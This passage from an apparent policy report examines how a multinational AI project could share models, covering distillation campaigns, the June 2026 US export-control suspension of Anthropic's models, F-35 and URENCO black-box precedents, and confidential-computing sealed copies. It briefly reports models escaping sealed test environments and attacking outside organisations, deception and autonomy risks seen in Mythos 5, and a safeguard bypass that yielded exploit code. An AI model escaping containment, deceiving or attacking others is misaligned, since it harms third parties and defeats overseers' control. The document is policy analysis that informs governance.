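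In April, a White House memo also accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale campaigns, and China's embassy called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build its Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Some researchers objected that there was no evidence for his claim, as Shen reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026).

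On 8 September, three American security agencies named six firms: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, which developed the model that Hugging Face had used. The agencies estimated that the firms had extracted billions of tokens, or word fragments, over millions of interactions since late 2024, MeriTalk reported. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless. It said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, as Chen and Li reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

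Evidence that some distillation took place also comes from outside the group of accusers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training domestic models on the output of American models, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

It is less clear how much ability the copies gained. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation the core of the firms' development strategy. But Kratsios conceded in April that the copies don't reproduce the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which supports tough action, acknowledges that the public record doesn't show how central distillation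 is to any particular laboratory.

The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes November's delays to Chinese models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5, partly to OpenAI and Anthropic's tighter blocks on distillation. If losing access to those companies' model outputs slowed the Chinese laboratories, the outputs were probably useful to them. But new limits on overseas computing took effect in the same month, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the delays. A joint project should expect distillation to shorten its lead over a capable rival, but not to give that rival an equal model.

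### Why a member is harder to stop than a customer

Anthropic could recognise the campaigns partly because they involved fraud. It compared IP addresses, payment methods and timing across supposedly unrelated accounts. A member government that wanted to distil the project's model would not need false accounts, because it would have a right to use the service. Its companies and universities might have that right too.

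A government's normal traffic would also be very large. If 100,000 officials each sent ten queries a day, they would pass 16 million exchanges, the total for all three laboratories, in 16 working days, and DeepSeek's 150,000 in little more than an hour of an eight-hour day. A quota low enough to prevent distillation would therefore make the service useless for running a government.

The custodian could look for suspicious patterns instead. Anthropic's warning signs are heavy volume in a few areas, repetitive prompts and content valuable for training. But a tax office that checks millions of returns with one standard prompt would show the first two. A custodian that serves all the members would at least see their traffic in one place. American companies, by contrast, have hesitated to share what they know about distillers because of uncertainty over antitrust law, according to Just Security.

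Restricting the strongest models to fewer users may help prevent distillation. By September, Anthropic had identified further attacks from seven laboratories in China, all against publicly available models. It had seen none against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use, though it may have missed some attempts. But the restriction works by keeping likely distillers out, and a joint project would have to give all its members access, including any who might distill the models.

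Even with proof, the custodian would find it hard to punish a member. A company can ban a customer on its own authority, but the other members would probably have to approve a ban on one of their own. The ban would also cut off hospitals and schools that had done nothing wrong, and the accused government could withhold its funding or leave the project. The United States has been cautious even with a rival's companies. As of mid-October, it had not put the accused model developers on its trade blacklist over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

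Technical defences also affect honest members. Zhou reports that Anthropic now stops users from altering a conversation's history, which limits attempts to extract the model's reasoning. A custodian could limit these attempts further by hiding the reasoning entirely, but a ministry might need that reasoning to check how the model reached a recommendation.

It would be more practical to permit some distillation openly. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that Kratsios himself distinguishes covert copying from legitimate distillation, which he says plays "a vital role" in open innovation. The custodian could make smaller models from the main one, test their safeguards and give them to members to run at home. Members would then have less reason to make their own copies. The project could also write penalties for covert copying into its founding agreement, before any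 member was accused of it.

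## Whether members can rely on access that one government can cut off

A member with API-only access depends on the custodian to keep the service running and on the host state to allow it. The host state is the greater worry, because the custodian has to obey local law whatever it has promised the members. In June 2026 the United States showed how quickly a government can cut users off, though the models involved belonged to a company rather than a joint project.

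### The June 2026 suspension

On 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, passed questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 came without the cybersecurity safeguards and went only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for finding flaws in important software.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying it now needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept running.

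Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same code.

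Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything.

Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger. But Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading.

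On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted some "trusted partners" from the licence rule for Mythos 5. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and work with it on protocols for current and future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. The US government therefore had more influence over Anthropic's releases after the suspension than before it, and had negotiated the terms with the company, not with the allies who had lost access.

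### Treating a query as an export

Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that certain exports now need a licence. Just Security notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about chips and chip-making equipment bound for China, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two legal grounds for the controls. The Commerce Department can place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and it can require licences when a controlled item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

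Treating API access as an export was new. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had advised that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought it lacked that power. The department had also never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

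Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was valid. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal authority plausible and suggested that a model's answer could count as controlled technology if someone needed it to develop a controlled item. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argued in response that the letter named no such items and targeted the models themselves. Gizmodo quoted Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, who thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict API access at all.

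The models went offline despite these doubts. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026), when the models had already been offline for eleven days. Commerce lifted the order a week later. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that such letters don't require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. He added that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" (S&P Global, 2026). Members of a joint project should assume that a host state can act on doubtful legal grounds and defend them afterwards.

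### What European bodies lost

Accounts differ on which model European bodies had before the order. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write in *Access is Not Safety* that on 2 June Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to organisations including NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. But Anthropic didn't release Mythos 5 until a week later. Anthropic's 2 June announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), concerns an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. It extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, which each had to meet security requirements before getting access.

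ENISA probably had no access to either model when the order came. In early June one of its officials confirmed that it had no active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, and the EU still had to arrange a secure way to use the model. So the order seems to have interrupted ENISA's negotiations rather than its work. It is less clear whether NATO had started using Mythos Preview.

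Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some organisations that already had Mythos Preview kept it, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco. The letter named only the two newer models.

ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, three months after its release, without access to the newer version 5.1. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* attributes the wait partly to long talks about the nature and scope of the access, so the export order doesn't explain the whole delay.

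### Requests for exemptions

Allied governments asked for special treatment while the order was in force. Britain sought an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). At the G7 summit in Evian in mid-June, leaders discussed a plan to let "trusted partners" use advanced American models. Diplomats told Reuters that these partners could be countries or companies, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post as *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*.

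It is unclear whether the G7 plan went any further. Lutnick's letter of 26 June used the same phrase, but the partners that regained Mythos 5 were American organisations. The exemption also covered their foreign employees, so a French engineer at an approved American company could use the model while the French government could not.

A host state may not need a legal order to cut off its partners' access. In September, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked developers to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute so that American agencies could test them first. A senior official said that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before developers shared the models with partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Washington dropped the request in October.

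The institute's access was voluntary, so the institute had no enforceable right to it. A joint project's treaty would have to cover informal requests as well as orders, or the host could still ask the custodian to delay a member's access.

### The argument for building separately

Christakis describes how French politicians from Jordan Bardella on the right to Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the left treated the suspension as proof that France was too dependent on American technology. Put more fully, their argument is that one government can withdraw the best models at short notice, perhaps when its allies need them, and that the loss would be serious. On this view, if no promise can reliably prevent this, allies should build their own models, alone or together.

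The June order showed that a host government can cut off access quickly. Whether a host would use this power against its allies is less certain. Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, argues that the order was not a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. The US government reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone. When it moved to compel the company, export law was the strongest tool immediately available, and that law treats Americans and foreigners differently. He compares the order to US controls on strong encryption in the 1990s, which restricted exports but not domestic use.

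This is a good defence of Washington's motives, but it should give members of a joint project little reassurance. Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. A custodian that serves governments would know which state each account belonged to, so it could carry out the same order by cutting off only foreign members and leaving the host's own ministries connected.

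June's suspension did modest harm to most users, who lost two models for less than three weeks and could fall back on older ones. One of the two had been on sale for three days. Delay matters more in cyber defence. At the start of June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. On that forecast, a three-month wait would use up between a quarter and a half of the time defenders have to find their own flaws first. A country that had rebuilt its tax office or hospitals around one model would also suffer more from losing access than customers did in June.

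Even if all this is right, a separate project might not end the dependence. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, who favour one, estimate that Europe has roughly a tenth of the United States' operational AI computing power, and expect the gap to remain substantial until at least 2030. Distributed training would let countries pool their existing chips, but it wouldn't give them more. Nobody has yet demonstrated the newest techniques at the scale of the largest models. The project would still need imported chips, which a foreign government can withhold.

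A multinational project would have a host state too. If Germany hosted the weights, Poland and Portugal would depend on German law. They might prefer that to depending on American law, especially since EU courts could hear a complaint, but another government could still cut off their access. Only a national project would remove that risk, and few countries could afford one.

The argument therefore supports having an alternative more than it supports giving up access to American models. Christakis warns that refusing them now would leave European banks and hospitals without one of the best tools for finding their own weaknesses.

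### Access gives no say over training

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey also argue that access alone does not make a country safe. Even a perfectly reliable service would give Sweden, their main example, no influence over how developers train and test a model or how fast they develop it. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey point to the summer's failed tests, in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations from environments that should have been sealed.

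Mythos 5, the model Europe was eager to get, was among those that behaved alarmingly. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write that Britain's AI Security Institute had never seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. They want developers to reward honesty during training and avoid reinforcing bad behaviour, but customers don't get to make those decisions.

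The same objection applies to full copies, since a member that receives finished weights had no part in the choices that shaped them.

Membership would give a state some influence over those choices, but how much depends on the voting rules. Under MacAskill's plan, with its American majority, the other members could rarely overrule the United States on training methods. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that a partnership would not be "safety-leaning by default". A vote also doesn't secure access, because a member could help choose the training methods and still lose the service if the host state cut it off.

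### What partners in the F-35 received

The F-35 fighter, Belfield's model for a joint AI project, shows how the United States has treated partners, as opposed to customers. Britain was the only partner in the programme's top tier and put about $2 billion into development. In March 2006 Lord Drayson, the British procurement minister, told a US Senate committee that Britain could not buy the aircraft without "operational sovereignty", meaning the ability to operate, maintain and upgrade it independently. President Bush and Prime Minister Blair endorsed that aim in May, and Britain signed the next programme agreement in December. But in 2009 an American programme official told Reuters that no partner would get the aircraft's source code.

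Britain and Australia share a reprogramming laboratory, where they prepare the data files their F-35s rely on to recognise the radars and weapons they may meet. Norway and Italy share another. The laboratories give these partners some control over how their aircraft behave without showing them the underlying code, but both are at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida.

Doubts about this arrangement returned in March 2025, after the United States paused military aid and intelligence for Ukraine. European politicians asked whether it could also disable their F-35s remotely. The F-35 programme office denied that the aircraft had a kill switch. Critics replied that a kill switch was hardly necessary, because the fleet depends on American spare parts and software updates. Canada put its own F-35 order under review.

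A member of a joint project can lose access to what it helped build and pay for. Turkey made parts for the F-35 and had paid about $1.4 billion, but in 2019 the United States removed it from the programme and withheld its jets because it had bought a Russian air-defence system.

API-only access would be more fragile than access to jets, because Britain could keep flying jets already on its soil for some time after a dispute, while an API account can be cut off within minutes. Britain's demand is still a useful precedent because Britain asked for particular abilities, not ownership of the design. Members of an AI project could likewise demand the right to keep using an approved model, adapt it and set their own filters during a dispute.

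### Treaty terms that would bind a host state

Defenders of central custody can fairly reply that Anthropic is a company, not a treaty body. The US government had promised its allies nothing about Fable 5 or Mythos 5, so it broke no agreement when it cut them off. A joint project could have a treaty, but only some treaty terms would have changed what happened in June.

The treaty would have to deal with export law directly, even if the custodian were an international organisation. American export rules count international organisations as foreign persons, so the June order would have covered such a custodian too.

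| Treaty term | Effect on an order like the one in June |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed access, with an exception for national security | None, if the host alone decides when the exception applies |
| Exemption from export licences, written into the host's own law | Removes the power that Commerce used, until lawmakers change the law |
| Immunity for the custodian's premises and records | Prevents a lawful raid, but not an order to the companies that supply its power or network |
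| Binding arbitration | Too slow to restore access within weeks, but could award compensation |
| Equal suspension for every member, including the host | Allows a cut-off, but makes the host's own ministries share the loss |

The exemption would do most to limit the host's legal power. In 2024 the United States exempted much of its defence trade with Australia and Britain from licence requirements. That exemption leaves out some sensitive technologies, but a joint project would need one that covered its most capable models.

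The United Nations' experience in New York is some evidence of how far a treaty restrains the United States as a host. Under the 1947 Headquarters Agreement, the United States must not impede the travel of representatives to the UN. It refused Yasser Arafat a visa in 1988 anyway, and the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva. Earlier that year, however, a federal court had stopped the government from closing the Palestinian mission, because Congress had not clearly overridden the agreement. An American court can therefore enforce a treaty against the government, unless Congress has explicitly overridden it with a later law.

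Suspending access for all members equally, including the host, would give the host a strong reason of its own to restore the service quickly. American organisations began to regain access to Mythos 5 after two weeks, while ENISA waited until September, partly because its security arrangements were unfinished.

Members would also want someone to be able to stop a dangerous model quickly, so a complete ban on suspensions would be unwise. The treaty could let the host suspend the service for everyone for a few days. Access would then resume unless a set majority of members voted to extend the suspension. This rule would have allowed time to examine the Amazon report without leaving the decision to one government.

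None of these terms would physically stop a host willing to break the treaty, so some plans add a backup copy that the other members could unlock after a cut-off. The United States might also refuse the stricter terms. It has little reason to give up the power to cut off access in an afternoon unless the other members contribute something it needs, such as Dutch chip-making machines or a large share of the cost.

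## How URENCO's partners supply centrifuges that buyers cannot open

Full copies make members independent but leak easily, while API-only access is easier to guard but also easier to cut off. For decades, the uranium industry has sold something in between, a working machine that the buyer can run on its own territory for as long as it lasts without ever learning how to build one. The best-documented seller is URENCO, an enrichment company that grew out of a treaty between Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany.

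### What a gas centrifuge does

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most reactors need 2% to 5%, and weapons need about 90%. A gas centrifuge raises the share by spinning uranium gas. *Areva/Urenco/ETC JV* (2004), a European Commission merger decision, describes the centrifuge as a vacuum tube containing a rotor one or two metres long that spins at 50,000 to 70,000 revolutions a minute. The slightly heavier uranium-238 moves towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre a little richer in uranium-235. Pipes carry the richer gas to the next stage of a chain called a cascade, and 10 to 20 stages may be enough for reactor fuel.

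Governments keep the centrifuge design secret because the same machines can also make bomb material if someone rearranges the pipes. Companies also keep it secret for commercial reasons. A modern centrifuge plant uses about 50 kilowatt-hours of electricity per separative work unit (SWU), the industry's measure of enrichment, compared with about 2,500 for the older diffusion process.

### The Treaty of Almelo

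In 1970, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany, which had each made progress with centrifuges, agreed in the Dutch town of Almelo to pool their work. The treaty, published by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office as *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), gave each country the right to an equal share in the joint companies that would build and run the enrichment plants. URENCO was founded in 1971.

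The partners combined their research into one programme under common secrecy rules, and none could use what it learned for anything else without the others' agreement. No information, licence or equipment could leave the three countries without a unanimous vote of a Joint Committee, which had one representative from each country.

The treaty also protected members against shortages. The joint companies had to do their best to meet every order from customers in the three countries, and they were obliged to meet an order if a government or its companies provided the rest of the money needed for new capacity. A member could leave after ten years by giving a year's notice, but the rules on secrecy and peaceful use would stay in force until the parties had agreed on replacements.

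These rules did not stop A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch subcontractor, from stealing centrifuge designs in the 1970s. The stolen technology ended up in secret programmes in Pakistan, Libya and Iran, according to *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013). The Dutch government later told parliament that the rules would have been adequate if people had followed them, and that the authorities had since tightened their checks and divided the knowledge among fewer people (Tweede Kamer, *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag*, 2006).

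### What France bought and gave up

In the early 2000s, the French state company Areva had a single enrichment plant, at Tricastin on the Rhône, which used the diffusion process. Pintat (2005) notes in a report to the French Senate, *Coopération dans le domaine de la technologie de la centrifugation*, that three of the four reactors next door were used only to power the plant. France had tried enriching uranium with lasers, but the method wasn't ready. It had abandoned its centrifuge research in 1978.

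Areva and URENCO told the Commission that a new French centrifuge would probably take 10 to 15 years to reach industrial use. They wanted approval for their deal, so they had reason to give a long estimate. But the American company USEC was no faster. It restarted its centrifuge programme in 1998 and expected to finish in 2008, but *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Rosenthal, 2011), a letter from the Dutch foreign minister, still described great technical and financial problems with the programme.

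URENCO had moved all its centrifuge design and manufacturing into a subsidiary, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), and agreed in November 2003 to sell Areva half of it. Before the sale could go ahead, the Almelo partners needed a treaty with France, which the four governments signed in Cardiff in July 2005. The treaty took effect on 1 July 2006, and Areva (2006) announced two days later that it had acquired its half of ETC.

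Areva owns half of ETC, but that doesn't entitle it to see the designs. The Cardiff treaty, reproduced in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007), requires the governments to ensure that owning shares doesn't give shareholders access to classified information. This applies to URENCO too, even though it originally owned the technology.

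In return for the machines, France accepted several other limits:

- Areva and the French government may not pursue commercial centrifuge research elsewhere unless they have offered the project to ETC and ETC has declined it.
- No French plant with ETC's machines may make weapons-grade uranium for bombs.
- Every such plant must stay under IAEA inspection, which France, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, would not otherwise have to accept.

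Areva expected to spend about €3 billion on the new plant, Georges Besse II, over roughly ten years, more than half of it on centrifuges. It also had to pay for its half of ETC and a royalty based on the capacity of the machines delivered.

The French anti-nuclear network Réseau "Sortir du nucléaire" complained in *François Fillon visite l’usine Georges-Besse2 au Tricastin* (2009) that France was paying dearly for a technology it couldn't see. But the new plant, Georges Besse II, used about a fiftieth as much electricity per unit of enrichment as its predecessor. It began producing in 2011, about three years later than planned, and reached its full capacity of 7.5 million SWU a year in 2016. By the Commission's figures, that is enough for 62 to 75 large reactors, more than France has.

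### From the factory to the cascade

The industry calls this kind of supply a "black box". The Dutch government's 2006 answers describe how it works at Tricastin:

1. ETC makes the centrifuges as a few large modules in its own workshops.
2. It ships the modules to France.
3. ETC's staff assemble them into complete machines on site.
4. The machines go into the cascades welded shut, and ETC supervises the start.
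5. Areva's subsidiary runs the plant, and ETC does any maintenance on the centrifuges.

ETC controlled even the building for the third step. Enerzine reported in 2008 that Areva had handed over the keys to the assembly hall, where a French subsidiary of ETC would put together machines from the Dutch and German workshops.

Areva's operators receive only what they need to run the plant safely and reliably. Pintat describes the licence more broadly, as covering all the know-how needed to design, build and operate the plant. The two accounts are compatible if the licence covers the plant around the machines but not the machines themselves. Paul Dawson, an ETC manager, explained it this way at a conference in December 2005, saying that the interesting things were "inside the covers of the machines" and that Areva would not see them.

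The Dutch answers don't cover who removes worn-out machines. Russia, which built three black-box plants in China, appears to have kept components hidden at this stage too. According to the trade-press article reprinted by Réseau "Sortir du nucléaire", Chinese organisations saw no components during manufacture, operation or removal.

Hibbs and Rengifo describe "gray" areas in which ETC has made exceptions to its secrecy and given limited design information to safety regulators and to people building the machines. In the United States, a few staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and URENCO's American subsidiary have received some of this information.

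| Who | What they do | What they may see |
|---|---|---|
| ETC's cleared staff | Design, make, assemble and maintain the centrifuges | Design information, where their work requires it |
| Areva and URENCO as operators | Run the plants | Operating information |
| Areva and URENCO as shareholders | Appoint ETC's directors and approve its budget | Nothing classified by virtue of their shares |
| Safety regulators | License the plants | Limited design information, for a few people |
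| International inspectors | Check the uranium and the use of the plant | The cascade halls, but not the inside of the machines |

According to Rosenthal's letter, the United States, Japan, Australia, the three URENCO countries, the IAEA and Euratom (the European nuclear agency) worked out a common method for inspecting centrifuge plants between 1980 and 1983. Inspectors may enter the cascade halls at short notice to look for changes to the pipework and take samples. This lets them check what the plant is making without learning how the centrifuges work.

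### Vetoes and the right to supplies

Under the Cardiff treaty, a committee of the four governments must agree unanimously before ETC can send its technology to any other country. The Dutch government also promised its parliament that it would approve a transfer only under a similar treaty, which parliament would have to ratify.

The governments can also veto changes in ownership. In 2013, URENCO's shareholders were preparing to sell, and the Dutch government wanted the power to approve buyers, take away their voting rights and dismiss directors. Hibbs and Rengifo report that the other shareholders and potential buyers warned that these powers would put investors off. Hibbs and Rengifo still thought a sale was unlikely to spread the technology, because the governments, not the shareholders, control access to it.

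France is in a much stronger position as a buyer than Anthropic's foreign customers were in June 2026. The treaty protects Areva's right to buy as many centrifuges as it certifies it needs. ETC may not discriminate between customers in the four countries, and the governments may not support any initiative that would impede their plants. France also has a vote on the committee that directs ETC, so the other three governments can't use the committee to cut off its supply.

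But one government could still hold up a shipment in breach of the treaty, and arbitration might not help, because a dispute goes to binding arbitration only if no other government objects "on security grounds". The machines already in France would still keep running during the dispute. A joint AI project should not copy the security exception, since a host state that cut off its partners would probably cite security.

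No government can withdraw from the treaty on its own before July 2036. If one withdraws then, the duties of secrecy, peaceful use and inspection continue until the parties make other arrangements for them.

### The plant in New Mexico

The United States has accepted sealed European machines too. URENCO and several American utilities applied in 1991 to build a plant in Louisiana, and in 1992 the three Almelo governments signed an agreement with Washington allowing it. The partners withdrew the Louisiana application in 1998, received a licence for a site at Eunice, New Mexico, in June 2006, and started building that August. The plant has been running since June 2010. The NRC's *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Facility Licensing* covers the project's history.

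The Eunice plant is now the only commercial enrichment plant in the United States, according to Power Magazine, and URENCO expects its capacity to exceed 7 million SWU over the next decade. NucNet's *Company installs first centrifuges at Eunice facility, targets 2027 completion* reports that the current expansion should add 15% by 2027. A second agreement, signed in Paris in 2011, would have let Areva build a similar plant in Idaho, but Areva never built it.

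American law can classify operating data from a centrifuge in the United States as "Restricted Data", even when the centrifuge is European, and such data normally can't go abroad. ETC might therefore have been unable to learn how its own machines were performing. The Paris agreement (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Agreement regarding the Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations*, 2012) solves this with a screening procedure. ETC and the plant's owner first write a guide to the data they expect, including the range of normal readings and the signs of failed machines. An American reviewer compares outgoing data with the guide and holds back anything unfamiliar. The NRC later audits a random sample of the data sent.

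The Paris agreement also limits the technology and its products to "peaceful, non-explosive purposes", and Rosenthal describes the 1992 agreement as largely the same in content. Partly because of this restriction, the United States has continued to fund its own centrifuge research for military needs. Members of an AI project might likewise use the shared model for civilian work while their defence ministries pay for a separate one.

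### Sealed reactors for Australia's submarines

AUKUS, a security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, plans to use a similar approach for submarine reactors. Australia intends to buy at least three American submarines from the early 2030s and later build a new class with Britain. In March 2023 the three governments announced that Australia would receive the reactors as complete, welded units that never need refuelling. Removing the uranium would be extremely difficult and would disable the submarine. Australia also committed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel for the programme.

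The seal here mainly protects the fuel, which is weapons-grade. Australian sailors have to run the reactors and deal with faults far from port, so they are training with the American and British navies and will learn much more than Areva's operators do. Australia has no nuclear weapons, so this will be a harder test of sealed supply than France was, but Australia has not yet received a reactor.

### What carries over to AI

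A sealed copy of a model is more like a centrifuge than like reactor fuel, to which Belfield compared model weights. The sealed model and the centrifuge both produce something useful on the buyer's territory while the maker keeps the inside secret. Some of URENCO's legal arrangements would be useful whether or not hardware can seal a model as securely as a weld seals a centrifuge.

The most valuable feature of URENCO's arrangement is probably that the seal applies to everyone. The Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which makes the centrifuges, also supplies them as black boxes to URENCO's own plants in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, so France didn't have to accept a lower status than the founders. A joint AI project could do the same by giving every member, including the host state, a sealed copy of the model and letting only the custodian's staff handle readable weights. The host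 would still have an advantage because it could seize the custodian's premises, just as the Dutch government could seize ETC's workshops.

Members could also demand a supply right like Areva's, covering new versions of the model and enough capacity to run them. The screening procedure from the Paris agreement might help with maintenance. A custodian would want error reports from its sealed copies, while members would worry that the reports contained their secrets. The two sides could agree in advance on a list of permitted data, such as temperatures, crash codes and query counts, and let a local reviewer check everything sent out. This would work much less well for the queries themselves, since no list can cover everything an official might type.

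### Where the comparison fails

A state that breaks open a centrifuge ruins that machine and still has to make rotors that survive enormous speeds, then build thousands of them. Pakistan needed years even with stolen designs. But someone who breaks open a sealed copy of a model can run it on other suitable chips almost at once. Delaying copying for a decade is enough for a centrifuge seal, while a model's seal has to hold at every site for as long as the model is dangerous.

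Enriched uranium also reveals almost nothing about the centrifuge that made it. But a model's answers can help train a rival model, as the distillation campaigns against Claude showed, so normal use can leak some of what the seal protects.

Misuse is also easier to define for uranium than for a language model. The licence for Georges Besse II allows enrichment to at most 6%, so a single sample above that level would show a breach. Inspectors need such a test because sealing the machines doesn't prevent misuse. Enriching 25 kilograms of uranium to 90% takes roughly 5,000 SWU, less than a thousandth of the French plant's annual capacity. A language model has no similar limit to test against, since the same answer about a toxin might help a hospital or a poisoner. A sealed copy would therefore need filters or logs inside the seal, and someone would have to decide what they should catch.

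Maintenance and spare parts give ETC some leverage over its customers, but perhaps less than one would expect. Some URENCO centrifuges have run for more than 25 years without stopping, so a plant could keep running through a long dispute with its supplier. ETC has more leverage when a customer wants to expand or replace its machines. An AI custodian would have this leverage much more often, because although a sealed model doesn't wear out, rivals may overtake it within months, and its owner will soon want the next one.

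The record of black-box supply also offers limited reassurance, because ETC's buyers had little reason to open the centrifuges. By early 2006, the Almelo partners had considered sending centrifuges to only two other countries, France and the United States, which could already enrich uranium and had nuclear weapons. Russia's supply of black-box centrifuges to China was probably a harder test. China has since built its own centrifuges, though it is unclear whether the Russian machines helped. A joint AI project would include members that couldn't build a frontier model themselves, and they would have much more to gain from opening their copy than ETC's buyers did from opening a centrifuge.

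Finally, the French deal took 31 months from the companies' agreement to the treaty's entry into force, and a frontier model would be badly out of date by then. The Cardiff treaty avoids repeating the delay because it covers whatever technology ETC develops later. This was fairly safe for centrifuges, since a better centrifuge does the same job more cheaply. But a new model may have dangerous abilities that the old one lacked, so members would probably want to decide again before sealed copies of it went out.

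## Running sealed copies of a model on members' territory

A sealed copy would let a member run a model without being able to read its weights, roughly as the welded centrifuges at Tricastin let France enrich uranium without access to their design. A file can't be welded, so the seal has to come from encryption and from the chips that run the model. In this technique, called confidential computing, a processor sets aside a protected area (a trusted execution environment, or enclave) and keeps everything else on the machine from reading it, including the operating system and the administrators. Cloud companies sell this to customers who want to hide their data from the cloud company itself, and a member hosting a sealed copy would be in the same position as the cloud company.

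### From the encrypted file to the answer

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out how a developer could run a model on a customer's premises without giving the customer the weights. In a joint project, the process would have five steps:

1. The custodian encrypts and signs the weights and ships the file to the member. The file is useless without the key.
2. The member's machine starts up, and its chips record a fingerprint of each piece of software as it loads. They sign the record with keys that trace back to the manufacturer. This signed report is the attestation.
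3. The custodian compares the report with its list of approved software. If they match, it sends the decryption key through an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave.
4. The enclave decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chips (GPUs), which have protected areas of their own.
5. Officials send queries over an encrypted connection and receive the answers.

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* argues that the check must work in both directions. The custodian wants proof that the machine is genuine before it releases the key, while the member wants proof that the enclave runs the agreed software and doesn't copy the member's queries to anyone. Because the member owns the cables, it can also limit what data leaves the building.

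The chips still have to compute on unencrypted weights, and sources disagree about how well the chips protect them. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that the weights sit unencrypted in the memory of NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, protected only by access rules. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) agrees about Hopper but says that Blackwell encrypts this memory. The memory is in the same package as the processor, so reading it directly would probably take a well-equipped laboratory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) reports that NVIDIA doesn't promise to stop that kind of attack.

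Sealing a model slows it only slightly if the software is well configured. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models with and without protection on a server with eight GPUs. With well-configured software, the throughput of a 229-billion-parameter model fell by about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. Losses were 30% to 40% with badly configured software, and 10% to 13% in training. Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai. They assumed the protection was secure and measured only its effect on performance.

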